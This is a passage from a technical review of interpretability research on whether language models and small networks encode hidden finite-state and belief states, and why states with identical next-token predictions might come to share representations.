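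*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training set-up caused this failure. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated tokens, so it had to learn which bins were close together. It learnt this only partly. A linear map from the tokens' embeddings to the true coordinates had an $R^2$ of 0.86. Without a precise representation of space, the model could hardly calculate the distance that gravity depends on.

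Vafa and colleagues had already tried continuous coordinates and found they worked less well. They had also tried a simpler two-body version, but the model still failed to recover Newton's law. Liu and colleagues got better predictions from continuous coordinates by adding noise to the earlier positions during training, which made the model less sensitive to its own errors. Vafa and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

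Context length also affected what the new model learnt. With a long context, it fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit and continued the curve. When the context held only the most recent positions, the model's activations encoded the gravitational force. Researchers have not run a comparable test on the lattice or Othello, in which a transformer can read only recent tokens and has to carry the state forward by other means.

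## Does finite-state structure appear in models trained on natural language?

English has no list of correct states, unlike Othello or a machine that the experimenter wrote. A researcher who suspects that a language model tracks, say, whether a text is in the first or third person can only test this indirectly, by checking whether the proposed state helps predict the next token and whether changing it changes the output as expected. Some researchers avoid the problem by putting their own machine into the prompt or the training text.

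The studies below show that similar contexts tend to have similar activations. This is weaker evidence than showing that two hidden states share a code in a pretrained language model, which none of the studies does. Contexts that count as "similar" also don't always have similar next-token predictions.

### Chains of features

In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer and found groups of features that they compared to finite-state automata. One pair of features accounts for variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE:

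1. The first feature activates on text in capitals, such as ARRAY, and raises the probability of an underscore.
2. If an underscore comes next, the other feature activates on it and raises the probability of more capitals.
3. If MAX comes next, the first feature activates again.

Only the token that the model emits links the two features. The Anthropic team pointed out that the model hadn't learned them as a unit, and that they fit together because of patterns in the text. The state is also visible in the latest token, so the chain doesn't show that the network can track a hidden state.

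Another chain comes closer to a shared code. Some Chinese characters are a single token, while others are split into a prefix and a suffix. After a complete character or a suffix, the next token can be either a complete character or a prefix. One feature activates on both complete characters and suffixes, and another activates only on prefixes. A machine that tracks only where characters begin and end is in the same state after a complete character as after a suffix, so it can treat them alike without losing any information it needs. The network may still distinguish them through other features.

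These chains come from an autoencoder with 512 features. Larger autoencoders split the same features into finer ones, which makes the chains more complicated, so we can't use the chains to count the model's states.

The Anthropic team also suspected that features with similar effects on the output point in similar directions. Their example was base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Single digits and other characters in base64 text have separate features, but the two features predict nearly the same tokens and their directions are close.

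An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extended the method to an 8-layer transformer, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Interpretable features therefore occur in deeper networks as well as one-layer ones, but finding them there doesn't show that they form the same kind of chain. A deeper network can also use attention to work out a state that the latest token doesn't reveal.

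### Searching ordinary text for belief states

An ideal observer's beliefs about three hidden states can be plotted as points in a triangle, as they were for Mess3. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in the open model Gemma-2-9B. Levinson grouped 16,384 sparse features by direction and fitted one of these shapes to each group's activity on web text. Thirteen groups passed the screening as candidates, and so did three groups of randomly chosen features, which served as controls.

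If a triangle represents beliefs, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed this test near the corners, in the interior, or both, and no control group passed. But there were only three controls, and if the five passes were distributed at random among all 16 groups, all three controls would fail about 29% of the time.

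The test is also biased towards the triangle. Suppose three features mark first-, second- and third-person text, and only one is active at a time. Each feature separates one kind of text from the other two, but the position in the triangle separates all three. The position could therefore predict better than any single feature, even if the model never represented any uncertainty between the three kinds.

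Levinson also tried steering, which means adding a vector to the activations, to make the model produce text typical of a particular corner. The best score was 0.42, for a group whose corners seem to correspond to grammatical person, compared with 0.36 for the best control group. The grammatical-person group was the only one that both steered well and passed the prediction test, but it passed only near the corners. In the interior, where the model would be uncertain, the best single feature predicted better than the position in the triangle.

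### Planting a hidden state in the text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, produced readable text with a known hidden state. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it at every token along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The current state of a machine with eight states in a ring determined the direction. At each token, the machine stayed in the same state with probability 0.95 and moved to each neighbouring state with probability 0.025. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

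A linear probe on this transformer explained 49% of the variance in an ideal observer's beliefs. The probe identified the correct state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the observer. Much of the probe's performance did not depend on the transformer having learned the ring. A control model was trained on text in which the state jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability, and the probe on that model still explained 41% of the variance on the same documents.

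The average activations for the eight states also formed a ring in the correct order, but the switches between states could have caused this. Just after a switch, the activations still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this pulls neighbouring averages together. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch in each document, the ring disappeared from the two main components of the activations.

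The averages still formed a fainter ring. With the states in the correct order, the best-fitting circle explained 38% of the variance between the averages, more than with any of the other 2,519 orders. The correct order had no such advantage in the control models. The eight steering directions are unrelated, so there is no obvious reason for next-token predictions to be similar in neighbouring states. But neighbouring states often lead to each other, so their futures are similar. The faint ring suggests that states with similar futures can have similar activations, though the averages were still distinct.

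### A graph learned from the prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, presented a finite-state machine in the prompt. They arranged 16 common words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid without regard to meaning. The prompt listed the words visited in a random walk on the grid. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had to predict the next word, which was always a neighbour of the current one.

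Park and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each word and plotted the two main components. With enough context, the averages formed a recognisable grid. To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model first learns the graph and then uses it to predict.

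They also placed the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The usual order remained visible in the first two components of the activations, while the scrambled order appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to predict from the scrambled order.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit predicts that whatever followed a word earlier will follow it again. Its previous-token heads copy information from each token to the next position, and its induction heads use that information to look up what came next before. On a random walk, every word that followed the current one earlier is a legal next word, so the circuit can predict legal next words without a map.

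Arditi switched off attention heads to test this. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to 0.30. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random lowered it only to about 0.85. The grid in the activations remained without the induction heads but not without the previous-token heads.

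The previous-token heads could produce the grid by mixing each word's vector with the vector of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors. A grid appeared after this single step.

A random walk around a ring of ten words shows how little this has to do with similar predictions. If the original vectors are perpendicular and equally long, one round of mixing gives the following values:

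| Distance between words on the ring | Cosine similarity after mixing | JSD between next-token distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.5 bits |
| 3 or more | 0 | 1 bit |

Neighbouring words end up closest together even though their next-token distributions don't overlap. The same is true of neighbours on the four-by-four grid, because no word borders both. Similar next-token predictions therefore can't explain the grid in Llama's activations.

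In Arditi's plot of individual activations, those for the same word form separate clusters depending on the word before it, even at layer 26 of 32. On a random walk, the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current word, so the model is representing one state in several ways, which is the opposite of a shared code.

Mixing doesn't fully explain the grid, because previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt but the grid appears late. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) proposes a theory of this delay in which the activations for each word converge to a tight cluster as the context grows, and the centres of these clusters move into the shape of the graph from layer to layer. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, also reproduced the grid and tried to reconcile the two accounts.

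Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and a representation of the whole graph work side by side. They mixed walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, and found both shapes in perpendicular parts of the activation space. Copying alone, they say, would have produced a single blend. But the components they plotted are perpendicular by definition, and mixing each word with its neighbours from both graphs might also leave traces of both shapes.

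Their interventions face a similar difficulty. They replaced the last activation in a prompt from one graph with the last activation from a prompt that used the other graph and ended in the same word. In late layers, this almost fully transferred the second graph's predictions, including moves that had never occurred in the first prompt. But those moves had presumably occurred in the second prompt, so its activation could already contain predictions copied from there. Normalised energy, their measure of fit to the ring, should also fall as context grows, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828.

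### Do activations have the same geometry as predictions?

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and some of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. Neighbouring days therefore have similar output distributions.

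Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the layer 28 activations and the output distributions for each answer, then fitted a curve through each set of averages, using Hellinger distance for the outputs. Distances along the two curves were strongly correlated, with $r = 0.99$ for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less strongly with distances along the output curve, with $r$ from 0.36 to 0.89.

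The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because if both curves pass through the days in calendar order, the distance along each curve grows with the number of days between two points. Even randomly placed points would give a high correlation if the steps between them were of similar length. Wurgaft and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 for a five-by-five grid of words learned from the prompt, where neighbouring words have no legal next word in common. That correlation is probably high largely because the surfaces were fitted to the words' known positions on the grid.

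Steering gives better evidence. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation along the curve from one day to another, the model's answer passed through the days in between, whereas moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't adjacent. Across the four tasks, outputs along the curve were about 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than those along the straight line. They also worked in reverse, searching for activations that would change the output smoothly. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

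*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that infers the mean of a distribution from its prompt. The activations for different means lie on a curved surface, and steering them along a straight line pushes the predictions away from the intended distribution.

These results link similar activations to similar outputs, but they don't show whether different states merge. Wurgaft and colleagues pooled "two days after Monday" with "three days after Sunday" before measuring anything, because the answer to both is Wednesday, so their averages can't show whether the model represents the two questions identically. Layer 28 of 32 is also close to the output, so one would expect its activations to reflect the prediction.

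### Hidden Markov models in the prompt

The closest test of whether pretrained models separate states with the same next-token distribution comes from Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. These came from four families, three of which were newly designed and so unlikely to be in the language models' training data.

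The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. The largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a predictor that is given the process but only the last three to five letters. A linear probe on the best layer's activations recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and model.

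Balcells and colleagues also tried to recover the beliefs from the correct next-token probabilities, to test whether the activations contain more than the next-token prediction. This works perfectly on Mess3, so Mess3 can't show whether the activations contain anything more. Two of the other families, Wing and Strata, emit only two letters, so their next-token distribution is a single number, which can be the same for different beliefs. For both families, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the next-token probabilities or their logarithms did. Results for the remaining family, Arch, were mixed.

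This is evidence that the model keeps more than its next-token prediction. But the comparison used only linear maps, so activations containing a nonlinear function of the next-token probability could have produced the same result. Some of the probe's success comes from a general memory of recent letters. For every family except Arch, probes did surprisingly well even on activations from sequences in which each letter was independent or depended only on the previous one.

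Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief in the activations at the last ten positions. In later layers, the output moved towards the prediction that the new belief implies, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect. Changing the belief usually changes the next-token prediction too, so this result alone doesn't show that the models use anything beyond that prediction. The researchers therefore also steered the beliefs in directions that leave the next-token prediction unchanged. Later layers reflected the change, but the researchers say it is unresolved whether it affects predictions beyond the current position.

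Settling this would require running the swap test used for states A and B on two beliefs with the same next-token distribution, then scoring the model's predictions of later letters. Measuring the distance between the activations for such pairs would also help. A high average $R^2$ makes it unlikely that a model merges most beliefs with the same next-token prediction, but a few pairs could still share a code.

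## Why would different states come to share a code?

All the explanations below allow C and C' in the five-state machine to share a code, because the two states have identical futures. The explanations differ on whether A and B should share one, since those states have the same next-token distribution but different futures. They also differ on which layers should merge states and when in training this should happen.

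In an ordinary transformer, different inputs almost never produce identical activations. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes a recent proof that a transformer with standard random initial weights almost surely gives every input its own activation at each layer, and that gradient training never makes two of these activations identical. Without a codebook, then, states can share a code only in the sense that their activations are close together.

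### From identifying the state to predicting the next token

Tamkin and colleagues speculated that codes merge in later layers because the network shifts there from identifying the state to forming its prediction. They noted that Elhage and colleagues had speculated similarly in 2022. The conjecture fits the decline in code purity that prompted it, but Tamkin and colleagues did not test it separately. If it is right, A and B should be far apart in early layers and close in late ones.

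The results for RRXOR and the grid walkers fit this pattern, as does some evidence from language models. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) shows that the next-token loss pulls a model's final activation towards the embedding of the true next token and away from all others. Probes also predicted the next token 15 to 20 percentage points more accurately from hidden states than from aggregated attention values. Final activations therefore contain a lot of information about the next token, but this comparison doesn't show that they have lost other information.

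The conjecture also does not explain why the network would remove the state instead of adding the prediction to it. In the five-state machine, A always follows a y and B always follows an x, so the residual stream starts from different embeddings in the two states. That difference remains unless a later layer cancels it or adds something much larger.

### What the loss rewards

Training rewards a distinction only if it lowers the loss somewhere. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient in a way that shows where the reward comes from:

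$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ is the copy of the weights that the network uses at position $i$. The terms with $i = j$ improve the prediction at the current position. The terms with $i < j$ exist because later positions read the vectors at position $i$ through attention.

Telling A from B can lower the loss at the position after the coin toss from 1 bit to zero, though it doesn't lower the loss at the toss. The terms with $j = i + 1$ can therefore reward the network for keeping A and B apart at position $i$ in every layer except the last, which no later position reads. No term rewards keeping C and C' apart at any layer.

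Wu and colleagues tested whether the later losses have this effect. At each position, their network received a random number $x_n$ and a switch that was on with probability $p$. It had to output $x_n$ if the switch was off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers if it was on. The network therefore doesn't need $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ but may need it later.

Two-layer transformers computed the sine at position $n$ anyway. They did so even with $p = 0.01$, when about 90% of these values are never needed ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$). Wu and colleagues then trained other networks "myopically", by removing the gradient terms with $i < j$:

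| $p$ | Error, ordinary training | Error, myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 1.26 |

A network that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.26, so the myopic networks learnt little. Loss at later positions can therefore make a network compute something useless at the current one.

Language models seem to depend on this less. Myopic training made models the size of GPT-2 only slightly worse, but its effect on a model with 2.8 billion parameters was no longer negligible. In the smaller models, most features that helped predict later tokens also helped predict the next one. Such a model could represent two states differently without any training signal from later positions, if the features that distinguish them also distinguish other states that differ in their next token.

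The experiment also shows that a network can keep a distinction that the loss doesn't reward. The ordinary networks' final activations still contained $\sin(10x_n)$, although the output map didn't use it and no later position could use it from that layer. By the same reasoning, the loss allows the network to merge A and B at the last layer but doesn't force it to. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026), a theoretical analysis, similarly finds that accurate prediction narrows the representation down only to a class of equally predictive alternatives, so something else must determine which one the network learns.

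### Looking the difference up again

A transformer can also merge A and B and recover the difference at the next position, by attending back to check whether the token before the coin toss was a y or an x. If the network does this, the loss at the next position is already as low as possible, so training no longer rewards keeping A and B apart during the coin toss.

How much this helps depends on how hard it is to recompute the information. In the sine task, a network that stores nothing has to read ten earlier numbers and compute ten sines in a single layer. Judging by their individual neurons, the myopic networks seemed to do a crude version of this, with the large errors shown above. Looking up one earlier token in the five-state machine is much easier. A long product of permutations is harder, because the answer depends on all the earlier tokens and their order.

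This explanation predicts more merging where the missing information is easy to look up, but no study seems to have tested that. The explanation also covers only why merging does no harm, not what would bring the two activations together.

### An idealised model of collapse

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) identifies a training pressure that could lead different states to share a code. The paper replaces the network with a simpler optimisation problem, in which each distinct context $j$ has a vector $h_j$ and each token $z$ has a vector $w_z$. These vectors are all free parameters, and the score of token $z$ after context $j$ is $w_z \cdot h_j$. The objective is the cross-entropy loss plus a small penalty on the length of the vectors. The paper studies the solution as the penalty shrinks to zero, as a stand-in for training an ordinary network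 for a very long time.

In this model, two contexts with the same next-token distribution and the same frequency get the same vector. This is because, for given token vectors, the penalty ensures that each context has a single best vector, which depends only on that distribution and frequency. Contexts that lead to A therefore merge with those that lead to B, and contexts that lead to C merge with those that lead to C'.

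The theorem of Zhao and colleagues goes further, and covers contexts that allow the same next tokens with different probabilities. Softmax can only approach zero for a forbidden token, so that token's score keeps falling relative to the scores of the allowed ones. The matrix $L$ of all scores splits into two perpendicular parts:

$$L \approx L^{\mathrm{in}} + R\, L^{\mathrm{mm}}, \qquad R \to \infty$$

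The first part, $L^{\mathrm{in}}$, stays finite. It sets the probabilities of the allowed tokens, so the scores of two allowed tokens $z$ and $z'$ differ by $\log(p_z / p_{z'})$. The second part separates allowed tokens from forbidden ones and depends only on which tokens are allowed. Because $R$ grows without limit, this part eventually determines the direction of each vector. The vectors for contexts with the same allowed tokens therefore converge in direction, which groups the contexts by the next-token partition.

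For example, suppose two contexts both allow tokens x and y and forbid a third token, z. The first context gives x and y equal probability, and the second gives x 0.9 and y 0.1. Let $R$ be the gap between the average score of the allowed tokens and the score of z. Shifted to have mean zero, the scores are $(R/3,\ R/3,\ -2R/3)$ for the first context and $(R/3 + 1.10,\ R/3 - 1.10,\ -2R/3)$ for the second.

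| Gap $R$ | Probability of z in the first context | Cosine similarity | Distance between score vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.84 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.98 | 1.55 |
| 30 | almost 0 | 0.998 | 1.55 |

The score vectors point in increasingly similar directions, but the distance between them doesn't change. This preserves the difference between 50% and 90%, so the model can still predict both contexts perfectly. A codebook might lose this difference because it selects codes by cosine similarity.

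TokFSM can provide little evidence on whether training groups states by which tokens are allowed, regardless of their probabilities. After a state and one digit, all the possible next digits are equally likely, so two such contexts that allow the same digits also give them the same probabilities. Complete states are more useful because some pairs allow the same first digits but give them different probabilities. In a randomly drawn machine of this kind, about 12 of the 4,950 pairs do so, an estimate based on the machine's design rather than a published count. If training does group states by allowed tokens, these pairs should share codes in the later layers more often than other pairs.

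### How far does the theorem apply?

Zhao and colleagues prove only that at least one best solution has this collapse, not that gradient descent finds it. They also assume that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. TokFSM does, with 128 dimensions and ten digits, but language models often have far more tokens than dimensions. Their model also has no later positions that could read a context's vector, so it describes a transformer's last layer at best. For A and B, it doesn't cover the layers that matter for the token after next.

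Zhao and colleagues tested the model's predictions on small transformers. One had four layers and learned about 400 distinct five-word contexts from simplified children's stories. After they trained it to within about 0.0001 of the minimum loss, its representations of contexts with the same set of next words had become aligned, as predicted. A 12-layer transformer trained on 100 stories showed a similar pattern. But contexts with the same next words may also contain similar words. For example, "Boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" became aligned, but they also resemble each other as sentences.

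The codebook network for TokFSM was much further from its minimum loss, at 1.269 compared with about 1.16 for a perfect predictor. The theorem therefore doesn't directly explain the codes that Tamkin and colleagues observed, although the same effect may already occur earlier in training.

Another theoretical result concerns individual training steps rather than the end point of training. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear approximation of training to show that the next-token loss mainly pulls together histories with the same next token, while its gradients tend to push apart histories whose next tokens differ. This doesn't settle the case of A and B, because each emits x or y at random, so their next tokens in the training examples match only half the time.

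In the same paper, Zhong and colleagues tested whether sharing a later token is enough to make two histories share a code. They used six-layer transformers trained to find routes through 100-node graphs, and compared final-layer activations for pairs of histories with different next tokens but the same token two steps ahead. On random graphs, the average cosine similarity was 0.051, against about 0.024 for random pairs. On street-like graphs it was 0.055, slightly below the baseline for random pairs on those graphs. With ordinary next-token training, a shared later token therefore barely makes final-layer activations more similar. This fits the idea that the last layer mostly encodes the next token, but the test doesn't include pairs like A and B.

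### Groups that appear before the collapse

Early in training, contexts can have similar activations even if they have no next token in common. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) demonstrated this with 800 inputs, each with a unique ID, a variety of colour such as "dark red" and a variety of shape such as "small circle". The correct output was a single token combining the basic colour and shape, such as RED_CIRCLE. With two colours and four shapes, there were eight possible outputs.

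Inputs for RED_CIRCLE and RED_SQUARE have different next tokens with certainty, so the JSD between their next-token distributions is 1 bit, the same as for RED_CIRCLE and BLUE_SQUARE. If activations depended only on the next-token distribution, all pairs of outputs should be equally far apart, and the theory for this kind of task predicts this as the end state. In the trained transformers, however, activations first became more similar for inputs that shared a colour or shape than for inputs that shared neither. This pattern was clear in the largest model after 30 passes through the data. By 10,000 passes it had weakened, and the activations had moved towards the predicted arrangement.

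Two more complex artificial languages also produced early groups that later weakened. Grouping by output was generally strongest near the end of the network, while grouping by shared attributes could remain visible in earlier and intermediate layers. This supports the idea that representations shift towards the prediction in later layers.

The early groups follow similarities between the inputs, and so do the TokFSM attention codes for states with the same first digit. One would have to track the codes through training to find out whether they follow input similarity or predictions, because a single snapshot could come from either stage.

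Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis explain the change with a simplified model that adds up learned vectors for the input tokens and rescales the sum to length 1. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the first training step moves the activations towards grouping by shared attributes, and that the best final solution groups them only by output. The theorems don't cover the training in between. Each input has only one prediction, so neither the model nor the experiments include two states that differ only in their later tokens.

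Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, give a related reason why a model could learn broad groups first. They start from a table of which words can follow which contexts and break it down into independent patterns, ordered by strength. A version of the idealised model trained with squared error learns the stronger patterns faster. In their example, the strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. Contexts whose next tokens partly overlap could therefore have close representations until the model learns the weaker patterns that separate them.

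### Merging during training

Recurrent networks provide the clearest evidence that training can merge the states for different input histories. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks to output whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. At first, the networks learned a separate state for each training sequence, so their states formed a branching tree. Around the time the training loss reached zero, the states began to merge. Once enough of them had merged to form a finite machine, the networks also became accurate on sequences much longer than those in training.

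Their explanation relies on continuity. Suppose two histories require the same outputs, and the network already produces the right output for the first. Moving the second history's vector closer to the first's will usually improve the second's output, so gradient descent may reduce the loss by bringing the vectors together.

To make this precise, van Rossem and Saxe model two nearby vectors that training can move freely, together with the outputs for every continuation in the training data. The squared distance between the vectors at the end of training is

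$$d^2 = \tfrac12 a + \sqrt{\tfrac14 a^2 + b^2}$$

The quantity $b$ measures how much the correct outputs differ across all continuations. If they differ for even one continuation, $b$ is above zero and the vectors stay apart. If they always agree, $b$ is zero and the formula reduces to $d^2 = \max(a, 0)$, so the vectors merge when $a$ is negative. Merging happens more easily with more training data, smaller initial weights and longer histories.

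For a recurrent network trained on the five-state machine, the model implies that C and C' can merge but A and B can't. The parity experiment is consistent with this, since all 103,460 pairs of histories that merged required the same outputs for every continuation. But it doesn't test whether the network would keep pairs like A and B apart, because in the parity task any two histories that require the same output now also require the same outputs later. Van Rossem and Saxe report similar results for randomly generated machines, which could contain pairs like A and B.

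Many histories that could have merged stayed separate, which left the final machine with far more than the two states it needed. This was partly because short histories don't meet the condition for merging. Some pairs of longer histories also didn't merge, perhaps because their vectors never came close enough during training. States like C and C' may therefore keep separate codes even in a network that has learnt the task perfectly.

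The continuity argument doesn't require recurrence, so van Rossem and Saxe also examined a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction. They found no clear merging in its hidden activations, but the number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, much as the number of states had in the recurrent networks. They conclude that more study is needed to understand how a transformer might learn an algorithm through such mergers.

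If the argument carries over to transformers, A and B can merge at the last layer, where the vector affects only the current prediction. In earlier layers, they should stay distinct if the network uses the vector for later predictions. This extension is a conjecture, and the result for modular subtraction gives some reason to doubt it. On the other hand, *Structure Before Collapse* found that contexts with the same output became more similar late in training. The two studies used different tasks, networks and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other.

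### Too few codes

A shortage of codes would also force states to share them. If a codebook had only four codes for the five-state machine, the best solution would be to merge C and C', which would not make predictions any worse. With three codes, A and B would be the next candidates for merging, at least in the last layer.

The TokFSM network had no shortage of codes, since it left most of them unused. But unused codes receive no gradient, so the network may not be able to start using them. Tamkin and colleagues found that starting with fewer codes reduced accuracy even though most codes ended up unused, which suggests that the number of codes matters during training. Some states could therefore share a code because new codes are hard to bring into use. This doesn't easily explain why states share codes so much more in layer 3 than in layers 1 and 2, since all three layers were trained the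 same way.

In ordinary networks, the corresponding limit is the number of dimensions. The groups in *Structure Before Collapse* were clearest in the larger models, so a shortage of dimensions can't have caused them, but it did seem to affect how long they lasted. In the most complex of the three languages, networks of width 8 and 16 kept more of the early grouping than wider ones did. This language had 16 categories of output, and placing 16 points at equal distances from each other takes 15 dimensions. A width of 8 is too small for that, and 16 is barely enough. The researchers suggest limited width as one possible reason, but also point out that this language is harder to learn.

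### Where the explanations disagree

The table shows what each explanation implies for the five-state machine and how well supported it is.

| Explanation | A and B | C and C' | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late layers shift to the prediction | Apart early, close late | Close late | Conjecture that fits several comparisons between layers |
| Loss gives no direct reward | Free to merge at the last layer; apart below it if later positions need the difference | Free to merge at any layer | Follows from the gradient; myopic training confirms the effect of later losses |
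| Next-token loss pulls contexts together | Close at the last layer | Close at the last layer | Proved in an idealised model; tested in small transformers |
| Too few codes | Merge after C and C' | Merge first | Conjecture; TokFSM had spare codes |
| Training merges histories with the same outputs | Apart in a recurrent network | Can merge | Derived in a simplified model; tested in recurrent networks, unclear in transformers |
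| Later positions recompute the difference | Can merge where looking it up is easy | No prediction | Conjecture |

The five-state machine isn't ideal for testing these predictions, because the latest token already distinguishes A from B. A better machine would emit p or q with equal probability, then emit five tokens that are each equally likely to be x or y, and then repeat the opening token before starting again. The histories pxy and qxy are like A and B. Both are followed by x or y with equal probability, but the machine will later repeat p after one and q after the other. The histories pxy and pyy are like C and C', because they differ only in an earlier x or y, which doesn't affect later tokens. All three histories end in y, so the latest token doesn't distinguish them.

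One could train two kinds of transformer on this machine, each with at least six layers. In one, attention can reach every earlier token. In the other, each layer can attend only to the current position and the one before it, so information about p or q has to pass through the positions of the coin tosses. One would then measure the distance between the activations for each pair of histories at every layer and compare it with the same distance in an untrained network.

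If a network merges states because it can use attention to retrieve the difference later, its middle-layer representations of pxy and qxy should be closer with full attention than with narrow attention. Myopic training on the narrow network would show whether loss at later positions keeps these representations apart. If it does, the myopic network should represent the two histories similarly and do little better than chance when it has to repeat p or q.

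The last layer of the narrow network would show whether training actively pulls together contexts with the same predictions or just doesn't reward keeping them apart. The middle layers have to carry the opening token, but the last layer doesn't need it during the first four tosses. The difference between pxy and qxy, which differ only in that token, should shrink in the last layer as training continues if there is an active pull, and otherwise survive as a leftover from the layers below. For pxy and pyy, a merger in the middle layers would support the continuity argument, since the theorem about next-token predictions applies only to the last layer.

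Varying the size of the codebook would test whether states share codes because there are too few. The machine has 13 states with different futures but only four different next-token distributions. If a shortage causes the sharing, pxy and qxy should share a code when the codebook has four entries and stop sharing it when the codebook has 1,000. If they still share a last-layer code with 1,000 entries, and the network is able to use enough of those entries, something else must cause the sharing.

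## Can training make a model keep such states apart?

If A and B share a last-layer code because the next-token loss doesn't reward separating them, a loss that also depends on later tokens should separate them. Researchers have trained transformers with several such losses, but mostly to improve planning, so their experiments test this idea only indirectly. We can still work out from each loss which states can share a vector.

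### Predicting more tokens

Multi-token prediction adds output heads that predict later tokens from the same vector used to predict the next token. In the five-state machine, the token after next is always x from A and always y from B. If the two states share a vector, the second head can do no better than give x and y probability 1/2 each, for a loss of 1 bit per prediction. Separate vectors reduce that loss to zero, so predicting two tokens ahead is enough to separate A from B. Separating C from C' doesn't reduce the loss for any number of heads, because every later token has the same distribution after both.

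For other machines, the model must predict further ahead. In the machine that repeats its opening p or q after five coin tosses, only a head that predicts the token six positions ahead trains the model to distinguish p from q at the opening position.

Separate heads also miss some distinctions however far ahead they predict. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove this in *The Belief State Transformer* with four equally likely sequences, written here as dxx, dyy, sxy and syx. The two tokens after d match, and the two after s differ. But in both cases each token on its own is equally likely to be x or y, so heads that predict the tokens separately can predict just as well if d and s share a vector. The same is true of RRXOR, where every third bit shows whether the previous two differ. Each bit after the first, taken on its own, is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was.

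Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025) avoid this problem in *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* by giving the model the true intermediate tokens when it predicts later ones. Given that x came next, the model should predict another x after d and a y after s, so d and s need different vectors. This joint prediction still has a fixed horizon, so it would miss the difference between p and q if the horizon were too short.

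### Predicting the next vector

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train the transformer to make its own next vector predictable. Let $h_t$ be the last-layer vector at position $t$ and $x_{t+1}$ the next token. A small MLP, $f$, predicts the next vector from these two alone:

$$\hat h_{t+1} = h_t + f(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

The training loss then has three parts:

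$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda_1\, \mathrm{dist}(\hat h_{t+1}, h_{t+1}) + \lambda_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid h_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \hat h_{t+1})\big)$$

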